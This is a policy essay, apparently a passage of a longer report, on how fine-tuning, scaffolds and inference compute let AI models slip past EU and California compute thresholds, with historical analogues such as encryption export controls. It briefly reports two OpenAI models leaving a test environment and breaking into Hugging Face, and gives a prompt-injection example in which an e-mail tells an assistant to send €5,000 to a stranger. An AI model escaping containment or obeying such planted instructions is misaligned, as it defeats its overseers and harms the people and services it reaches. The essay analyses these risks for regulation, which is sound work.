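The Commission deliberately chose a high figure. Its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning should create no provider duties, so that companies can build on existing models without much paperwork. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but it enforces the act based on them. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

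### A fivefold gain that crosses no line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and releases it. Another company then trains it further to use a set of programming tools. This further training takes 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, 1% of the original computation, and would occupy about 200 A100 chips for a week. It improves the model's performance on programming tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, which is at the low end of the gains that Davidson and colleagues calculated from published papers.

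Performance on the enhanced task: 5 × 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the systemic-risk line

Training computation in total: 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> = 4.04 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 40% of that line

Line for the modifier: 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 33 times what the company used

The extended model performs at programming like a model the act would presume to be risky, but it falls below both European thresholds and even further below the American ones. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have treated the result as the same model and expected the developer to keep a running total of training operations. But a hundred additions of this size would bring that total only to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

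The example may overstate the danger. The gain applies to programming, whereas systemic risk concerns models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that programs as well as an ordinary one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is probably well behind the most advanced models of late 2026, so exempting it from the systemic-risk rules may do no harm. The factor of five also comes from research on models that are now old.

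The European rules can also apply below these thresholds. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the one-third figure is only indicative, so a smaller modification could in principle still make its author a provider. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its computation is below 10<sup>25</sup>. The criteria, listed in an annex to the act, include how autonomous the model is and which tools it can access. But officials have to notice such a model first, and no one is obliged to report a model below the threshold.

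Modifiers who cannot know or estimate how much computation went into the original model use fixed thresholds instead. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the threshold for models with systemic risk as a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for other models as a third of 10<sup>23</sup>. The latter is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, slightly less than the 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in the example, so the company in the example would exceed the threshold if the original developer had kept its figures secret. It would then have to document its changes and its new training data, but not test the model for dangerous abilities.

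Companies may also modify a model several times. Three rounds of training that each use 15% of the original training computation add up to 45%, but no single round exceeds a third. Orrick notes that the Commission has not specified whether to count such rounds together. A company that adds only a scaffold and better prompts uses no training computation. It builds an AI system around the model without modifying it, and the duties for systems depend mainly on what people use them for.

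### Leading models below the American line

Until recently, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations seemed certain to include the most capable models, even if it missed less capable ones. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that cast doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure already includes the training that follows a model's first and largest training run. A different way of counting would therefore not bring these models above the threshold.

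The same disclosure shows how much a model can improve between its first training run and its release. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, because o3 had been taught to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between their models are rough.

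Some of Anthropic's models may still exceed the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that its largest models had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. If so, the company still has duties in California, but only for those models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supported 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point when it backed SB 53 and had been recommending 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than a small competitor.

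### Whether the threshold still works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training computation as a first filter, not as a precise measure of danger. Regulators would use it to decide which models to examine, while tests of the models themselves should determine what safeguards they need. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it at almost no cost, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. Developers also have little to gain from using less computation to stay under a threshold, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but they are expensive and come later.

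Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run. They argue that researchers have no established formula relating later training to performance, and that developers repeat this training too often for constant recounting to be practical. They add that it makes little difference to the total, since fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original computation and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. The arithmetic is correct, but it also means that the total barely changes even when capability rises substantially. Heim and Koessler themselves cite gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training computation.

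Toby Ord's objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is more fundamental, because it concerns improvements that users can get without training the model further. His rule of thumb is that increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

effective training computation ≈ training computation × (increase in inference compute)<sup>0.7</sup>

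A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, far above every regulatory threshold in force. The model in the earlier example would need only ten times the usual inference compute, since 10<sup>0.7</sup> is almost exactly 5, and it would not need any training on programming tools.

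The main limit of this rule of thumb, which Ord states himself, is that many techniques eventually stop helping, however much computation the user adds. Newer models seem to have this problem less often, since AISI found that the most recent ones it tested kept improving up to 50 million tokens on computer security tasks. The user also pays for the extra computation every time. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. That price rules out mass use but is low for someone with one important task, such as breaking into a particular company.

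Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult. The present rules separate models that could be dangerous from models that could not, but Ord points out that a combined figure would depend on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be above the threshold in one use and below it in another. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10<sup>24</sup>, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. This rule would be workable because it depends on something the developer knows before release, but by late 2026 it would cover a great many models.

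A regulator could also lower the threshold to allow for later improvement. To catch every model that a twentyfold gain could raise to the level of 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold would have to be 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Heim and Koessler report that training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate developers would reach the lower threshold about two years sooner. Many more small companies would have to notify the authorities, mostly about harmless models.

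Treating the training computation threshold as a first filter is a good response to complaints about false alarms, because a developer whose model is above 10<sup>25</sup> can argue that it is less capable than the figure implies. The Commission advises such developers to describe the tools they expect the model to use. Models that the filter misses never get that examination. The filter therefore works reasonably well for finding the handful of companies with the most advanced models, provided the threshold is low enough to include their efficient ones. It works badly for finding outsiders who make an unremarkable model much more capable, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

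### Rules that do look at additions

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, European rules address add-ons in detail. The European Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, from the start of the first large training run until the model is no longer in use. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Under the code, testers must give a model the kind of scaffolding and tools it is likely to have in use, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out its abilities. Providers must update their risk report if new tools, further training or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

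California has a weaker version of this duty. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a large developer decides for itself which modifications are substantial and explains its criteria in its safety framework. A developer does not have to publish a report when someone else connects a tool to its model.

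The AI Act uses the phrase "substantial modification" in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules apply based on how a system is used, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the act or changes its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change takes over the provider's duties, and the system needs a new assessment. If a bank bought a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and then connected it to customer records so that it could judge loan applications, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system.

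This approach handles additions far better than a threshold does, but only for the uses legislators listed. An agent that searches a company's network for weaknesses may fit none of them. The EU has also postponed the rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products, as Gao Ya of the Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

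Companies' own safety frameworks could fill some of the gap, because a company can decide to retest a model for any reason. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, for example, required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, even if the underlying model was the same. But most frameworks commit companies to little, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

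The percentages depend on criteria that SaferAI's own staff had helped to develop, and they measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they do. Companies may have revised the frameworks since. The details are more informative than the totals. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that are not already on their lists, and combining a model with a new tool is a likely source of such risks. Many also promised only that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a developer that promised only to consider a step can hardly violate its framework by not taking it.

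### Testing with room to spare

Other proposals add safeguards at each control point, from the model to the people and organisations it might harm. Their value depends a good deal on whether the weights are public, because a developer cannot change or recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to act before a model reaches a dangerous level, with a safety margin for abilities that appear unexpectedly. Suppose a developer plans to strengthen a model's safeguards once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer tested with a poor scaffold, and a better one could add 15.6 percentage points, the typical gap in Liu and colleagues' study, it should act at about 34%. Testing with several good scaffolds and a high token limit would cost more but allow a smaller margin.

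A safety margin burdens developers whose models would never have become dangerous, and customers who wait longer for those models or get restricted versions. Its size is also largely a guess, since the gains from enhancements vary so much. But a margin is one of the few measures that work for a downloadable model, because the developer applies it before release. It should be larger for such a model, because outsiders will have years to improve the model and the developer can't recall it.

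Repeat testing reduces the guesswork for models that a company still controls. The European Commission already expects it from providers of systemic-risk models, and Anthropic plans to go further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Unlike an official inspector, these evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to be there.

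A thorough test is fairly expensive. At AISI's cost of about $10 an attempt, 100 tasks with ten attempts each in five scaffolds would cost $50,000 per round, not counting the staff who read the results. A large developer can afford that every few months, but a university group that releases a small model probably cannot. The more serious objection is that testers can try only the add-ons they know about. For downloadable models, a bad result after release can still be used to warn possible victims, but the release cannot be undone.

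### Duties for the makers of add-ons

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2025 that rules for the original developer can fail if others are free to make its model more dangerous. They thought direct duties for these later developers might be justified where the original developer cannot control the risk. They also recognized the main objection, that such developers are numerous, varied and often small. Under such duties, a student who writes a scaffold over a weekend would need to understand the law before sharing it.

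The AI Act already has a limited duty of this kind. A company that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs to comply. Most free, open-source tools are exempt. Legislators had a good reason for the exemption, since volunteers have no contract with the people who use their code and might stop publishing it if they had to meet this duty. However, much agent software is free and open-source.

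Even a broad duty on tool makers would do little about the hardest cases, in which an attacker runs both a downloaded model and downloaded software. A good tool for finding weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders, as the attacks of autumn 2026 showed. The seller of a commercial framework could check its customers' identities and keep logs, but an attacker could avoid the seller by copying an open-source framework or asking a model to write one. Duties on tool makers therefore suit products that companies sell and maintain.

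### Permissions and identification

A service can limit what a connected agent may do there. A bank could give a customer's AI assistant a separate key that allows payments of up to €200 a day, and only to people the customer has paid before. If a hidden instruction in an e-mail told the assistant to send €5,000 to a stranger, the bank would refuse. The limit would work with any model and any scaffold, including downloadable ones, because the bank enforces it on its own computers. OpenAI staff recommended restrictions of this general kind in 2023, along with human approval for important actions.

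Permissions are inconvenient. For example, a customer who wants to pay a new builder has to approve the payment in person. Frequent requests can lead people to approve them out of habit, as they did with macro warnings. Permissions also restrict only agents that use the access they were given, so an agent that has stolen an employee's password has all of the employee's permissions.

Identifying AI agents would let services tell them apart from people and trace each agent to whoever runs it. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that could carry information such as the system's name and its history of incidents. An online shop could then block one faulty agent without blocking every customer who uses an assistant. But identifiers could also let companies follow people's activities across services. They would also depend on the cooperation of agents' owners, since someone who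 runs a downloaded model can remove the identifier or imitate a human visitor. A service could refuse all unidentified traffic, but then human visitors would have to prove they are human.

### Reporting incidents and withdrawing access

Tests before release cannot predict every combination, so regulators also need to know what goes wrong. Providers of systemic-risk models in Europe must report serious incidents, as must developers of models above California's threshold. These requirements may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高 reported, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By November,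 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

McCandlish said that reliance on a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家. Basing a duty to report on what happened, rather than on how the developer trained the model, would avoid this problem. Reporting would take staff time and cause companies some embarrassment, and a report with too much technical detail could help other attackers. Companies may also investigate less thoroughly if they must report whatever they find. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, the developer usually doesn't learn of the incident, so only the victim or the maker of another product involved can report it.

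A developer that runs its model on its own computers can act on a report within minutes by closing an attacker's account, disconnecting a tool or lowering the token limit for everyone. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to order a provider to take a model off the European market. Withdrawing a model would disrupt every business that had built a product on it, so officials will probably hesitate to use this power over a problem with one add-on. A narrower order, such as one to disable one kind of tool until the company fixes a fault, would do less damage.

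Withdrawal fails almost completely for downloadable models. The AI Office could stop a company from offering the weights in Europe, but people would keep the copies they had and could get more from elsewhere. Withdrawal works better for closed models, but imperfectly, because when a developer closes an illegal reseller's account, the same customers may regain access through a new one the following week.

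### Strengthening the targets

The remaining control point is the target, where it doesn't matter whether the attacker's model was large or small, rented or downloaded. The NCSC is the clearest advocate of this approach, since it believes ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Once a hospital has repaired a fault in its software, no agent can exploit that fault, whatever its tools.

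But the hospital has to pay for this, although it neither built the agent nor earned anything from it. Small organisations often have nobody to do the work, and some older equipment has no fixes. Fixes also can't protect some targets, such as a person who believes a convincing message from a supposed relative. Governments could shift part of the cost by requiring software makers to support their products for longer, or by paying for security staff whom several small hospitals could share. The work is growing in any case, because software makers are issuing more security fixes, and every organisation that uses their products has to install them before an attacker's agent finds the faults.

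## How far the historical cases can guide AI policy

The seven historical cases, from clustered computers to gun conversion parts, show several ways an add-on can get past a rule. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people remember cases like macro viruses and armed drones, where something went wrong. Add-ons that existing rules handled well, such as printer cables, are rarely written about.

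### The add-ons nobody remembers

Suppose inventors attach 1,000 add-ons to regulated products, and 20 of the add-ons give users an ability that the rules should have controlled. A historian who studies only those 20 could describe accurately how each one got past the rules. But she could not tell whether the rules had failed for 2% of add-ons or, if there had been only 40 in all, for 50%.

To get a fair sample, researchers would draw items at random from a list that someone compiled without knowing how things would turn out, such as all the equipment that manufacturers registered for American telephone lines in one year. For each item, they would record whether it gave users an ability the rules aimed to restrict, whether a rule applied anyway, and how long any response took. The sample would have to be large. If 2% of add-ons get past the rules, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of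 containing none of them, while a sample of 300 should contain about six. Official lists also leave out home-made add-ons, such as the first insulin programs, which may be the most likely to escape the rules. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count 5,000 macro viruses as 5,000 add-ons or as one.

Recent writing on AI has the same difficulty. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, draws lessons for SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It compares the bill with American steamboat laws, the food laws of 1906 and the Red Flag Acts, which required someone to walk ahead of early motor vehicles. The note concludes that regulation succeeds only when it includes technical expertise, central oversight and ways to adapt. This may be true, but the note uses only laws that failed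 to prevent harm or caused some. Testing the claim would also require looking at successful laws to see whether any lacked those features. The steamboat laws are the most useful case because Congress legislated three times, in 1838, 1852 and 1871, so a reader can at least compare successive attempts.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, chose cases differently. He selected nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. His set therefore includes some successes. In the 1970s, geneticists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared the resulting organisms might spread and cause cancer. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed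 on restrictions under which the work could resume. Rules therefore sometimes come before the harm, though four cases are too few to show how often either.

### Who saw it coming

The delay in regulating networked computers is harder to excuse because the problem had been foreseen. Willis Ware, the RAND computer scientist who testified to Congress in 1983, had described much of the danger at a computer conference in April 1967, when an organisation's users typically shared one large machine through terminals. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) warned that outsiders could easily steal a permanent password, that a clever user might alter the software to let himself in, and that existing laws might prove inadequate. He expected networks to "inevitably go international" and wondered whether a foreign government might attack the defences of a company's network.

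Ware then chaired a Pentagon task force on the subject. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) concluded that existing technology could not secure a system open to users without security clearance on unprotected lines. It added that the computer industry would eventually have to supply safeguards. The task force nevertheless recommended relaxing the Pentagon's existing ban on shared systems so that people could gain experience with them.

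According to the foreword of a 1979 reissue, the Defense Science Board report containing this advice remained confidential until October 1975, and civilian agencies and industry generally had no access to it. But secrecy is only part of the explanation, because Ware's 1967 paper was public. *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970) urged people to work out safeguards before collections of personal data spread widely.

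The engineers who built the Arpanet, the military research network that preceded the internet, had reasons for not acting on security. MIT Technology Review's *Cyber Insecurity* reports that they did not want security added to their requirements and assumed enemies would need years to learn how to get in. According to Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), they also worked mostly with friendly colleagues and had little idea that two dozen connected sites in 1972 would grow into a network of billions of devices. The same article describes a proposal to identify every user, which was rejected on the view that people had a right to be anonymous. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that the usual story about trusted colleagues was incomplete.

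Vermeer writes that the internet's risks to human safety and national security were largely unforeseen at its origins. That fits the network's eventual size and its connection to power stations and other machinery, but not espionage, which Ware had described. The regulatory lag was 17 months if measured from the Los Alamos break-in, and seventeen and a half years if measured from Ware's talk. Better forecasting would have done little for the owners of the computers that the 414s entered in 1983, who needed to change the default passwords.

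Still, people remember Ware's warnings because they came true, which is another selection effect. In the 1960s, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them. Kennedy may have exaggerated, or his warning may have helped produce the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and so kept the prediction from coming true. Officials who hear a warning cannot tell whether it is exaggerated, and acting on every warning would be very expensive.

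In AI, Anderljung and colleagues publicly warned about post-deployment enhancements in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act. The European Commission later deliberately set a high threshold, one-third, for modified models. If add-ons do make the training thresholds ineffective, officials will have made a choice that turned out badly, and better foresight alone would not have prevented it.

### Encryption and the cost of restricting too much

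American controls on encryption were the opposite mistake. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s almost nobody outside the US government had much use for it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key, and businesses began to want encryption for banking and later for online shopping. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them.

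Vermeer recounts that the National Security Agency first tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. In 1979 it began talking to universities, and the two sides agreed on limited security reviews, but the agreement did not last. For roughly two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and generally refused to let companies export strong ones unless someone kept a spare decryption key for authorised requests.

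The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. A 40-bit key, a common limit for exported software in the mid-1990s, has about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test them all in about 13 days. The job is ideal for a cluster because the computers can split the list and hardly have to communicate, so a hundred of them need about three hours. For a 128-bit key, the search would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long.

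Determined foreign users obtained strong encryption despite US export controls. Vermeer finds some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and Lewis says the American companies regained their lead only after the restrictions ended. The controls also weakened security in the United States. They slowed the use of strong encryption there, and the designers of some technical standards included a weak "export-grade" option, which attackers could later trick computers into using. Researchers found such weaknesses in 2015, and again in 2023 in a radio standard for emergency services.

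In 1996 a National Academies study concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and court cases about free speech made the controls harder to enforce, and by about 2000 the government had lifted most of them.

People still disagree about what the police lost. Vermeer cites FBI director James Comey's 2014 objections to end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, so a wiretap yields only scrambled data. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, refused an American request to build in access for the authorities, arguing that it would weaken security and lead to more crime. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the crimes that police failed to solve because of encryption with the frauds and thefts that encryption prevented, but prevented crimes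 leave no record. The controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, so the NSA probably gained some years of easier interception, but outsiders can't judge how valuable those years were.

Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any AI policy that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The comparison with encryption is sound for weights that a developer has already published. It is weaker for unpublished weights, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, whereas reconstructing a leading model's weights takes an enormous amount of computation.

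### The law of the horse

Some lawyers doubt that new technologies need their own rules. The federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, recalled a law school dean who was proud that his school offered no course on the law of the horse. Courts hear many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student learns more from the general law of contracts and injuries. Easterbrook thought the same about computer networks. He wrote that lawyers' beliefs about computers were "highly likely to be false", so lawyers should not try to design special rules. A footnote in his article may itself be an example, since it says that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had never had a security breach. The Morris worm reached MIT in 1988, so the footnote was wrong unless he meant only its newer login system.

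His advice was to clarify existing property rights and let people bargain over them. If a copyright rule turned out badly, authors and readers could agree on something better, provided the original rule was easy to reverse. This is persuasive for copyright, where the parties can find each other and make a deal, but a hospital cannot bargain with an unknown attacker before a computer break-in.

The historical cases partly support Easterbrook's preference for general laws. Laws against murder and explosives apply to a drone bomber without mentioning drones. But general law fitted the 414s' break-ins badly, so Congress added a ban on unauthorised access, which was itself fairly general.

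Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the same law can have different effects in different surroundings. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website of the 1990s could not. The law against selling pornography to children had always tacitly depended on sellers being able to see their customers. Lessig identified four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, meaning the way the world is built. On a network, the architecture is computer code, which people can rewrite. A government could, for example, encourage browsers that signal to websites when a user is a child.

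Microsoft's macro block and DJI's no-fly zones show how much code can do without any law, but both companies could withdraw the protection when they chose. Lessig also worried about secrecy. The online service AOL allowed only 23 people in a chat room, and users would probably have thought the limit was technically necessary, although a programmer had simply picked the number. A government that regulates through code can hide its decisions in the same way. Likewise, someone whose AI assistant refuses a request may not know whether the law, the developer or a fault is responsible.

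Easterbrook and Lessig disagree less about AI than the titles of their papers suggest. General law can forbid a result, such as stealing from a bank account, whatever tools the thief used. But someone still has to decide whether the bank, the developer or the customer should install safeguards against the theft, and that decision depends on how the system works.

### When waiting helps

In *Computer Privacy and Computer Security*, Ware (1974) proposed a broad privacy law for government but preferred specific laws for private companies, introduced as people discovered particular difficulties. Waiting gives legislators time to learn and avoids writing an early mistake into law.

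Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast a mistake can be corrected. Suppose a new add-on causes €40 million of harm a year, and a government is considering a rule that it thinks has a 60% chance of stopping the harm completely. If the rule fails, the harm continues and compliance wastes another €30 million a year. Officials would know the right rule after a year's study, so waiting costs €40 million. If they act now and can correct a bad rule after a year, the expected cost is 0.4 × (40 + 30) = €28 million, so they should act. If correcting it takes ten years, the expected cost is €280 million, and they should wait. This calculation does not apply if the harm during the year of study could be permanent or catastrophic.

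SB 1047 shows how quickly an early rule can become outdated. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and cost more than $100 million. The Washington University note cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price, a developer could use more than 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before spending $100 million, so the effective threshold would have more than tripled without a vote. Starting in 2027, the bill let officials change the operations threshold but not lower the cost threshold. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the operations threshold, which might have covered some of the efficient models that current laws miss. Legislators removed that clause after industry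 objected.

### What is different about AI

Vermeer compares his four technologies on characteristics that affect how governments can control them.

| Technology | Dangerous? | Both civilian and military uses? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that officials can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
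| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some entries are debatable. The "no" for risks reflects the internet's early years, and the row for genetic engineering describes the science at the time of Asilomar. Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style international control might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment. AI with minimal risks could follow the internet, where private bodies set most standards. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the geneticists' approach of agreeing on shared limits to the approach taken with encryption controls.

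A hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, is easier to control after release than almost anything in the historical cases. The Commerce Department could not slow down a computer that had already reached a foreign laboratory, but an AI developer can watch for misuse and change the model for every customer at once. This favours lighter rules at release and stronger duties afterwards, because many mistakes can be corrected. The drawback of monitoring is that someone has to examine what customers do.

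Downloadable models support the opposite conclusion. Easterbrook wanted first decisions to be easy to reverse. By that test, a developer should be more cautious about publishing weights than about withholding them, since it can publish later but cannot recall copies. Caution also has drawbacks, as the encryption case showed. Defenders and independent researchers lose a useful tool, and the delay may achieve little if a competitor soon publishes a similar model.

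Unlike a rifle, AI can also help to build its own add-ons. A language model can write scaffolding, test it on a set of tasks and revise whatever failed. Volunteers needed years to develop and refine their insulin programs. If a model shortens such work to days, a ten-year regulatory lag like that for GPS would allow far more combinations than it did in the 1990s. Regulators can use the same models to search for dangerous combinations, which helps with Weitzman's problem of having too many possibilities to examine. But they still have to hold hearings and give companies time to comply, and AI will probably speed up those steps much less. On balance, this difference favours safeguards that work against many add-ons, such as limits on payments, over rules that name each one.

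Training a leading model still requires thousands of scarce chips, which officials can count, so models are easier to control than drones or personal computers were. Prompts and scaffolds are harder to control than add-ons for guns were, because making them requires no such chips. Vermeer warns that even controlling the hardware may fail if people can eventually create dangerous models on ordinary computers.

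Agreement about the danger of AI is also weaker than it was for nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of those for nuclear war, and that governments were unlikely to agree on strong controls unless the danger became clearer. The Hugging Face break-in and the attacks of autumn 2026 have since given officials specific incidents to study. These incidents make it easier to agree on reporting and computer security, but they are little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

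Vermeer's categories are also useful only if officials can tell which kind of AI they are dealing with, and an add-on can move a model to another category after release. A small downloadable model might pose minimal risk when its developer publishes it, and internet-style standards might be enough. If someone later builds a scaffold that lets it break into hospital computer systems, the model becomes dangerous while remaining cheap, and by then thousands of people may have copies.
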